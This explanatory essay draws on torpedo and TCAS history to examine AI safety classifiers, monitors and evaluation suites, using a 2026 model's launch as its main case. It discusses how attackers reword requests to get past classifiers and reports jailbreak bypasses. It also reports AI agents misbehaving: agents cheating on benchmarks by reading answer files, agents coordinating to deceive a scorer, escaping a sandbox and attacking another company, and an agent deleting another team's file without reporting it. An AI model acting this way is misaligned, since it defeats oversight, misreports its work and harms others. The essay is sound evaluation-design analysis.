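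On 24 December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing. Other captains had similar results. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the captains. That was a reasonable guess for any single patrol, since captains sometimes miss. Finding out whether the torpedo was at fault required test firings that didn't depend on a captain's aim.

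Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, tested his torpedoes' depth settings in June 1942 without the Bureau of Ordnance's approval. His crews fired torpedoes into a fishing net from 850 yards and measured where the holes were. The torpedoes had run 11 to 15 feet deeper than set. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Bureau objected on technical grounds, Lockwood repeated the test, and on 1 August the Bureau confirmed an error of 10 feet. By then, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired over 800 torpedoes with very little success, and the Navy had removed several captains from command for supposed incompetence or timidity, though Cox thinks some of them deserved it.

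Once crews corrected the depth, more torpedoes exploded too early. In April 1943 the submarine Tunney fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit the carriers but exploded before reaching them. Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder asked to disconnect it, and their superiors refused. According to NavWeaps, many disconnected it anyway once they were out of sight of land. Cox adds that some then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes on each.

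Because of the refusals, the Navy's records credited some attacks to an exploder that the crew had switched off, and overstated the size of some ships. An AI monitor's log could become misleading in the same way. If staff quietly run their agents through an unmonitored account because the monitor keeps stopping them, it will raise fewer false alarms and seem to have improved.

The Bureau conceded in late April 1943 that the exploder could go off early at shallow settings. In May it proposed that torpedoes travel 700 yards before arming, instead of 450, and proposed further restrictions on how crews fired them. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, rejected the longer distance. On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet's submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic exploder. Lockwood had supported his request with captains' reports and decoded Japanese radio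 messages that described the early explosions. The messages were especially good evidence because the Japanese had no reason to protect an American captain's reputation. Submarines in the south-west Pacific, under a different admiral, kept the exploder until March 1944.

The next fault was in the contact mechanism. The submarine Tinosa fired eight torpedoes at a stationary tanker from 850 yards, all at the ideal angle, and returned with convincing evidence of the defect. Lockwood's staff dropped ten dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven failed to go off. The shock of a square hit kept the firing pin from striking hard enough, so a perfect shot was the most likely to fail. Until they had repaired torpedoes, captains could aim for a glancing hit. The first submarine with a full load of repaired torpedoes left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943.

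Each torpedo fault had hidden the others. Suppose three independent faults each spoil half of all well-aimed torpedoes, so that one in eight works. Repairing one fault raises this to one in four. A captain who fires eight well-aimed torpedoes would then expect two to work instead of one, but there would still be a 10% chance that none did, so he might well report that the repair had done nothing. An AI monitor can also fail at several steps in a row. It may cut off the end of a long transcript, score the rest too low, and send the few cases it does flag to a reviewer who dismisses them. If operators record the step at which each known miss occurred, they can tell whether a repair fixed the step it was meant to fix, even when the total number of misses barely changes.

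Most accounts blame the Bureau for the delay, though The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* argues that new information calls for substantially rewriting that history. Even if the Bureau had better reasons than most accounts suggest, the captains had no quick way to have anyone else test a disputed fault.

### How pilots and controllers changed TCAS

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is an alarm that airliners carry as a backup to air traffic control. It queries nearby aircraft's transponders, radio devices that reply automatically, and estimates how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. It first warns the pilot to look for the other aircraft. If the two keep converging, it tells the pilot to climb or descend.

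The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced TCAS in stages. In an early form of shadow mode, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights in 1982, with the display hidden from the pilots while observers watched how it performed. In 1987 Piedmont flew another 1,200 hours with the display visible, and pilots and observers filled in a questionnaire after every alert. United and Northwest then flew early commercial units for about 4,500 hours between them. According to the FAA, almost everyone involved concluded that TCAS was safe, effective and ready for wider use. Regular service began in June 1990.

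By October 1991, about 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers had answered FAA questionnaires. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992) lists 359 needless alerts during normal air traffic procedures, 86 cases in which pilots responding to TCAS moved more than 1,000 feet from their altitude, and 30 in which they needlessly broke off a landing approach. Some pilots had begun to ignore TCAS or turn it off near airports. Controllers, who had to deal with aircraft leaving their assigned altitudes without warning, were more hostile to TCAS than pilots were, and some wanted the climb and descend commands disabled.

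Reports like these are good at revealing a kind of fault but poor at measuring it. The counts don't show how many alerts were correct, and people overstated some events. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) noted that an FAA contractor checked 23 reports of deviations over 1,000 feet and found that only five had been that large. People can also misremember what an alarm said. In July 1991 an airliner over Ontario descended towards another because its captain thought he had heard a command to descend. Canadian investigators found no evidence that TCAS had given any incorrect alerts. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1993), a letter from the US accident investigation board, argued that flight recorders would give a fuller account of how crews reacted.

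The questionnaires and recordings indicated that the cause was TCAS's inability to account for aircraft leveling off at their assigned altitudes. Controllers often tell one aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet and another to descend to 11,000, which keeps them a safe 1,000 feet apart. But if an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and was 1,500 feet below another, TCAS calculated that it would reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds, which was about when TCAS issued a command. Sometimes TCAS told the climbing aircraft to keep climbing and the descending one to keep descending, so both flew through their assigned altitudes.

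While engineers worked on new software, the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II) and Nuisance Resolution Advisories* (1994) explained the fault to pilots and suggested that they limit their vertical speed to 1,500 feet a minute within 2,000 feet of the target altitude when a conflict was likely. At that speed, the aircraft in the example would need a minute to reach the other's altitude. The bulletin also told pilots when to expect the repair. The developers of the Patriot missile system had given its crews a much vaguer warning in 1991.

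The FAA had not handled every stage well. Testers had noticed the needless alerts before TCAS entered service, but officials and industry decided not to study them further because Congress had set a deadline for installing TCAS. They let pilots switch off the climb and descend commands during the final approach, and some airlines then required pilots to leave the commands on.

In 1992 the industry also disagreed about how fast to make the repair. The FAA's planned change cut the warning time by a fifth or more at low altitude. Officials feared that more pilots would stop using TCAS, so they wanted to release the change before completing the full validation they had skipped earlier. They cited a 1978 crash at Pensacola, Florida, which happened after a flight engineer turned off a different alarm. Boeing and two of the three TCAS manufacturers thought it safer to tolerate the false alarms until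 the tests were finished. GAO saw merit in both positions. The FAA agreed to show its test methods and results to a committee of pilots, controllers and manufacturers before releasing the change.

Questionnaires could not show whether fewer needless alerts would mean more collisions. To find out, Drumm (1996) and her team examined about two million simulated encounters derived from real aircraft tracks, as described in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 6.04a*. For each encounter, they compared the outcome without TCAS with the outcomes under the old and new software. They counted both the near-collisions that TCAS failed to prevent and those it caused.

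In one type of encounter, earlier versions could bring two aircraft within 100 feet of each other even when both pilots followed instructions. The new version resolved every such case, and it caused near-collisions no more than 2% of the time in any type of encounter. In four types it caused more than twice as many near-collisions as an older version, but the team expected those types to be very rare in real traffic. The simulations deliberately used difficult manoeuvres, so the 2% figure does not predict the rate on ordinary flights. It is still far better evidence about misses than a fall in complaints would have been.

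### Why one set of reports worked better

TCAS took longer to repair than the Mark 14, whose main faults the Navy fixed in less than two years. The first revised TCAS software became available in late 1992, about two and a half years after regular service began, and airlines had until the end of 1994 to install the mandatory version. Pilots still moved further than necessary, so engineers developed another version, whose performance standard dates from 1997.

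The FAA and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance treated operators' reports differently. The FAA asked for reports on TCAS from the start, so a pilot who filled one in was helping with an evaluation. Pilots and controllers also sat with the manufacturers on the committee that reviewed TCAS. A submarine captain who complained about his torpedoes seemed to be making excuses for a failed patrol. The Bureau was also judging complaints about a weapon it had approved, and until Lockwood's tests nobody else had produced their own evidence.

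The TCAS fault was also easier for users to prove. A pilot who heard an alarm and then saw the other aircraft level off knew what had gone wrong, but a captain who heard no explosion could not tell whether his torpedo had missed, run too deep or failed to go off. The war also made it harder for the Navy to spare torpedoes for tests, though it made each faulty torpedo far more harmful.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

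Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously and they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

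The 5% includes correct fallbacks, but false ones must have greatly outnumbered them if misuse was at all rare. In the earlier example, 20 of a million daily sessions are harmful. If 5% of the million sessions, or 50,000, fell back, at least 99.96% of those 50,000 would be harmless.

The average also hid large differences between users. A biologist could hardly use the model, even though a novelist might never have triggered the classifiers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

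Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the number of ordinary harmful requests that the classifiers miss and gives some protection against people who disguise their requests.

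Suppose, for example, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and the dangerous ones start at 80. An attacker finds a wording that lowers every score by 30. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, a dangerous request that would normally score 80 now scores 50 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 40, that request is still blocked, and the only requests the attacker can get through are those that would normally score 70 or less, which are less harmful. This wider margin also fails if the attacker can lower scores by 40 or more.

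The fallback made a margin this wide easier to accept. Most users would rather get an answer from Opus 4.8 than none at all, so each false alarm did less harm and Anthropic could tolerate more of them. Even so, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### The safeguard that users could not see

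When Fable 5 detected work on building advanced AI models, one of its safeguards deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers began to protest within hours of the release. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

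Anthropic's case for hiding the safeguard was partly practical. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden one can be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees each block can keep rewording a request until one version passes, and a developer who expects this has to block a wider range of wordings. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

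The critics replied that people need to know whether a tool is doing what they asked. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected that he could lose access to a leading model for his work without being told. Others opposed the restriction itself, an objection that making the safeguard visible did not address. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, and Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

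Secrecy also kept users from correcting the safeguard. Anthropic may have been right that it had very few false positives, but users who received a weakened answer by mistake couldn't report it. Users could also blame the safeguard for too much. If 1% of Fable 5's answers were poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03% were weakened on purpose, the safeguard would be responsible for only about 3% of the poor answers. But an AI researcher could suspect it every time they got a poor answer, and would have more reason to than most users because the safeguard was aimed at work like theirs.

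An operator can get some of the benefits of secrecy without altering anyone's answer by running the classifier in shadow mode and having reviewers read what it flags. Attackers then get no signal to learn from, innocent users still get full answers, and the reviewers can count the mistakes. If the harm would be too serious to allow, the operator has to block the request, and a visible block at least lets an innocent user object.

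Anthropic settled on making fallbacks to Opus 4.8 visible and sending developers who used the model through its API a reason for each refusal. A reason can be useful without helping attackers much. A user who sees "Flagged as AI development" knows what to appeal against, but not which words or actions triggered the flag.

### From suspension to Fable 5.1

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone, ending Fable 5's first period of live use after three days.

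The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often.

The next change, on 7 August, went in the opposite direction. Anthropic released a narrower biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the original blocked almost all biology queries because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Over the summer, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained it. People could now ask about symptoms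 or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions, but requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to another model, by then the newer Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The announcement also described this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that let people use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Blocking such a search became a mistake only when the rule changed, so the classifier can interrupt people less without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

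Anthropic measured the 60% cut in interventions against Fable 5's previous safeguards, presumably July's stricter classifier, so the drop since launch may be smaller. For example, if that classifier had raised interventions from 10 to 15 per 100 sessions, a 60% cut would leave 6, which is only 40% below the level at launch.

Customers had given Anthropic good commercial reasons to make these changes. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

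### Did the classifiers start to miss more?

A fall in fallbacks is good evidence that users face fewer interruptions. It gives almost no information about misses. Suppose a classifier used to flag 1,000 requests a day, of which 10 were harmful, and a new version flags 150:

| Requests flagged a day | Old version | New version, if it misses nothing more | New version, if it misses half of what the old one caught |
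|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless | 990 | 140 | 145 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases. Someone would have to test the new version on harmful requests to tell them apart. Anthropic and others did run such tests, and the company published these results:

| Release | Evidence about misses |
|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. One outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests. |
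| 1 July, stricter cyber classifier | It blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, US government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". |
| 7 August, narrower biology classifier | Anthropic verified that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested the cyber safeguards. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. |

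These results make a complete collapse of the safeguards unlikely. A universal jailbreak would have been the most damaging failure, and skilled people had looked for one without success. But a classifier can resist universal jailbreaks and still miss many individual harmful requests. The partner's result at launch comes closer to measuring the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, but Anthropic's announcement did not give the number of requests, and real attackers can send more than one message. The 99% in July applies to one technique that engineers had trained the classifier to catch, so it is weak evidence about other techniques.

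The August statement is the least informative, and it accompanied the largest cut in fallbacks. "Generally" could mean 99% or 80%. If Anthropic ran the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, it could have published both recall figures without revealing the requests.

The August change may have caused few additional misses. Moving a threshold usually trades false alarms for misses, but Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which can make it better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. The original classifier also blocked so much ordinary biology that it had a lot of room to improve. For example, it could allow a question about a blood test without allowing anything close to weapons research. A small rise in misses is therefore more plausible than a large one, but this is an inference and not a measurement.

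### Why complaints push thresholds one way

Innocent users complain when a classifier blocks them, but attackers who get past it do not report it. A company that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its classifier, even if everyone involved is acting in good faith.

The monitor in the earlier example raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and misses one of 20 harmful sessions. Suppose one in ten of the people it wrongly flags complains, and engineers respond by raising the threshold twice:

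| | At launch | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Complaints a day | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Recall | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Harmful sessions missed a day | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Reports of misses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company's dashboard shows each change as an improvement. The increase in misses may appear only months later, when a victim or the police trace harm back to the model.

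Security researchers supply some of the missing reports, because they gain money or reputation by finding misses. Their reports can have a much larger effect than complaints do. One report about Fable 5 led to export controls, an 18-day shutdown and a stricter classifier. A classifier may therefore loosen gradually under steady complaints, then become much stricter suddenly after an alarming discovery. Neither the number of complaints nor the publicity around one bypass measures how often the classifier is wrong.

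Complaints can also make it harder for an operator to find attacks that its tools missed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required that all traffic on the model be kept for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and identify false positives. Business customers wanted more privacy. In September, Anthropic let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system was ready. Under that system, customers will keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. The customers' wish is reasonable, but Anthropic has less data from those accounts to search for attacks that its classifiers missed.

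### Getting reports of both kinds of error

An operator can correct for this bias by collecting evidence about misses as routinely as users supply evidence about false alarms. To find false alarms, the operator first tells users when their requests are flagged, giving a general reason and a way to appeal. If 300 of the 400 successful appeals in a month concern people asking about their own laboratory results, the operator knows which exception to write. Attackers can appeal too, so a reviewer should look at the request before anyone releases the answer. Many people will not appeal, so the operator also needs to review a random sample of flagged requests to estimate how many were harmless.

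Operators have to look for the attacks that a tool misses. Seeded tests can estimate recall if there are enough of them. Paying outside researchers helps find attacks that the operator's own staff would not think of. Anthropic opened a programme for submitting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned in July. A successful bounty submission shows that an attack works but not how many people use it, so staff should also search past traffic for the same technique.

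Someone then has to decide how serious each reported bypass is, and the June suspension showed how much can depend on that decision. The government imposed export controls, while Anthropic considered the bypass minor because it had reached only the safety margin. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions: how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the method. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Someone besides the developer should also do the scoring. If companies agree on such a scale before the next dispute, it will be harder for a developer to dismiss an inconvenient report, as the Bureau of Ordnance did, or for officials to overreact to a minor one.

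Before releasing a looser version, the operator can run it and the old version on the same harmful cases, much as Drumm's team ran old and new TCAS software on the same encounters. This detects smaller differences than two separate tests would, because the cases that both versions catch or both miss cancel out. Suppose that of 300 cases, the old version alone catches 12 and the new version alone catches 3. Their recall differs by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance if each version had been tested on a different set of 300. But if the two versions were equally good, each of the 15 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and there would be less than a 2% chance that the old version would catch 12 or more of them. The operator should then find out what those 12 cases have in common before deciding whether having fewer false alarms is worth missing such cases.

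A public notice of the change should give the false-positive rate and recall for both versions on the same cases, and list separately any requests that the operator has decided to allow. Readers could then tell whether the classifier had become more accurate or the rules more lenient. Attackers will read the notice too, so it should report recall for broad types of misuse and leave out the examples the classifier missed.

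## How far can a new evaluation suite be trusted?

Operators can learn from a monitor's mistakes every day, because reviewers read its alarms and blocked users complain. An evaluation suite, by contrast, produces a score before a release, and if the score is wrongly reassuring, nobody may find out until the model does something that contradicts it. By then the developer may have used the score to justify giving the model to every customer. A suite that misses one dangerous model puts all of that model's users at risk at once, whereas a monitor that misses 5% of harmful sessions lets them through a few at a time.

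### Faulty tasks and graders

Many graders check whether a model reached the right answer, not how. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 hacking tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer file from the test's infrastructure. Counting those passes as failures lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. Cheating made some models' scores up to five times too high.

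Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by NIST, a US government standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, passes that involved cheating made up about 15% of all attempts (41.5% × 37.1%), roughly 50 times the NIST rate. Differences in the models, the setup and the definition of cheating may explain much of the gap, but anyone who had read only the NIST audit would have thought cheating was negligible.

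Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The models also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure, so an auditor who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

An audit sometimes changes a benchmark score very little. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. After staff removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

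People can also make errors when they write up the results. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several charts that had labelled Fable's results as Mythos's. The two names refer to the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so a reader could have mistaken the more restricted version's score for the less restricted one's.

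### Weak attempts to bring out a model's ability

A low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the testers gave the model too little time, poor tools or the wrong settings. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews Anthropic's tests of how well that model exploits software flaws. Given two hours, Opus 5 was close to the stronger Mythos 5, but given six hours it fell behind. A suite that stopped at two hours would have missed most of the difference and underestimated Mythos 5 more than Opus 5.

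A model does not always perform best at its highest effort setting. Another correction to the Fable 5 system card was that the model had done best on one benchmark at "high effort", not "max effort". Testers therefore have to try several settings before concluding that a model can't do something. They also have to allow for retries, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

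### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. The suite will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Running it thousands more times will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to the real rate of 10%.

Models sometimes act on the knowledge that their work will be scored. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning during training, "This hack can satisfy the test." A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic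 scorer. Agents escaped from their sandbox and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score well rather than to look safe, so the incident is only indirect evidence that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Developers can partly check for this by monitoring ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It found no deliberate underperformance. This evidence comes from real work, but it is uncertain what share of such behaviour the monitor catches.

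### When safeguards interfere with the measurement

Outside testers had trouble measuring Fable 5 because its classifiers kept intervening. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI scored the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers counted in the higher score.

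The interference also affected Frontier-Bench, a coding benchmark. According to thezvi, the classifiers triggered 42% of the time with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5, a drop of 88%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* does not give those figures but is consistent with them. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and it says in a footnote that Opus 4.8 stood in whenever a classifier refused a request to either model.

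Anthropic reported that Opus 5 beat every other model on this benchmark, but that doesn't show whether it is a better programmer than Fable 5. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 60% of the tasks, Opus 5 could solve 55% and Opus 4.8 could solve 25%, and that Opus 4.8 takes over the whole task after each refusal. At the reported refusal rates, Fable 5 would score 45.3% and Opus 5 would score 53.5%, so the weaker model would score about eight points higher. That might still be the right comparison for a customer whose work triggers the classifiers as often as the benchmark does, but most customers' work triggers them less often. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

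Testers can measure how much safeguards affect a model's score by running the model with and without them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards.

For a dangerous ability, a score with the safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user can get from the model, but it could badly underestimate what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights. Testing without safeguards overestimates what ordinary users can get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra protections it has in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, but real users also face those protections.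 A release decision needs both kinds of score, labeled to show which safeguards were on.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public set of 17 safety benchmarks. One of them, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In an example Faisal gives, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

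The benchmark covers 20 models. For each one, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the model cheated in each of 25 scenarios, then averages the 25 results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

Each scenario can contribute at most 4 percentage points to a model's score (100 / 25). Dividing the gap between two models by 4 therefore gives the smallest number of scenarios that could account for it:

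| Comparison | Cheating rates | Gap in points | Fewest scenarios that could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.2 | 62.8% and 4.1% | 58.7 | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 50.9% and 4.1% | 46.8 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.1% and 4.1% | 10.0 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.0% and 4.1% | 3.9 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 4.1% and 0.8% | 3.3 | 1 |

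The first two gaps are far too wide to come from one or two unusual scenarios, so a buyer can be confident that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 cheat more than Fable 5.2 on tasks like these. The last two gaps might disappear if Gray Swan replaced a single scenario. Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats cannot make up for a small number of scenarios. Suppose a model always cheats in 4% of all possible scenarios and never in the rest. A random set of 25 scenarios has a 36% chance of containing none in which the model cheats, a 38% chance of containing one and a 26% chance of containing two or more. The measured cheating rate could therefore be 0%, 4%, 8% or higher, and repeating the same 25 scenarios would give the same result every time.

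Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If testers run k scenarios m times each, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, then

effective sample size = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 25 scenarios, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 500 runs give about as much information as 48 independent runs. More runs of the same scenarios could never raise that number above 50. The scenarios may not be independent either, because they share 11 environments.

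All the models faced the same scenarios, which makes comparisons fairer. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can check whether a model does worse in all of them or only in one. Suppose one model cheats more than another in three environments, less in one and equally often in the other seven. If the two were equally honest, there would still be a 31% chance that the first would do worse in at least three of the four environments where they differ. Choosing the best of 20 models adds another source of error, because the winner has probably had some luck.

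An operator should ask what counted as cheating before choosing a model by its cheating rate. The benchmark includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. A company mainly worried about deleted files needs the results for file deletion, since the average could hide them. It should also ask whether the model version, tools and instructions tested match its own.

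A low cheating score for agents tested alone is weak evidence about how they will behave in a team, so operators who run agents in teams need to know whether the agents in the test worked alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did.

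A good result on one hazard may not carry over to another. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google's newest models were among the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Results also depend on whether success is measured per attempt or per participant. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, 2.8% of attempts broke a model's safeguards, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once.

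Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Outsiders therefore can't look for faulty items and have to rely on the company's error reports and changelog. Gray Swan pays for the public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a buyer should ask which of the ranked companies are its customers.

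### Checks that earn a suite trust

Researchers can test a suite directly by building models with a known fault and checking whether the suite flags them. They also need similar models without the fault, because a suite that flags every model would otherwise get a perfect score. Even if the suite flags ten out of ten faulty models, its miss rate could be as high as 26%, by the calculation used earlier for seeded tests. Testers also need enough access to the model and its training data, as the earlier exercise with a hidden objective showed.

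Another approach is to put the known fault in the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in coding tasks, so software can record when a model takes one. It doesn't rely on human or AI judges, who can be unreliable. But it doesn't measure shortcuts that nobody planted, and the models in Kouremetis's study changed their methods when a prompt ruled out some of those methods.

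Agreement between independent suites is useful if they do not share tasks or judges. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK AI Security Institute tested them on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis found that all but one of 22 models cheated, so the evidence that models commonly cheat on hacking tasks is fairly strong. Neither result supports Gray Swan's ranking, which covers ordinary tasks and newer models. Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Anthropic's reason, quoted in VentureBeat, was that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

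Running a suite several times shows how much a score varies by chance and can expose an inconsistent grader. Testers should also rerun the suite whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards. For example, Fable 5's benchmark scores could become outdated each time Anthropic adjusted its classifiers, even if the model itself stayed the same.

The hardest check is to compare a suite's predictions with incidents after release, because many incidents go unnoticed or unreported. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that soon after the attack on Hugging Face, other developers found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Officials said even that attack fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

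Public complaints fill only part of this gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and readers can't calculate rates from them without knowing how much people used each model. They are more useful for finding behaviours that a suite doesn't test. If users repeatedly report agents deleting files and the suite has no such scenario, its developer can add one.

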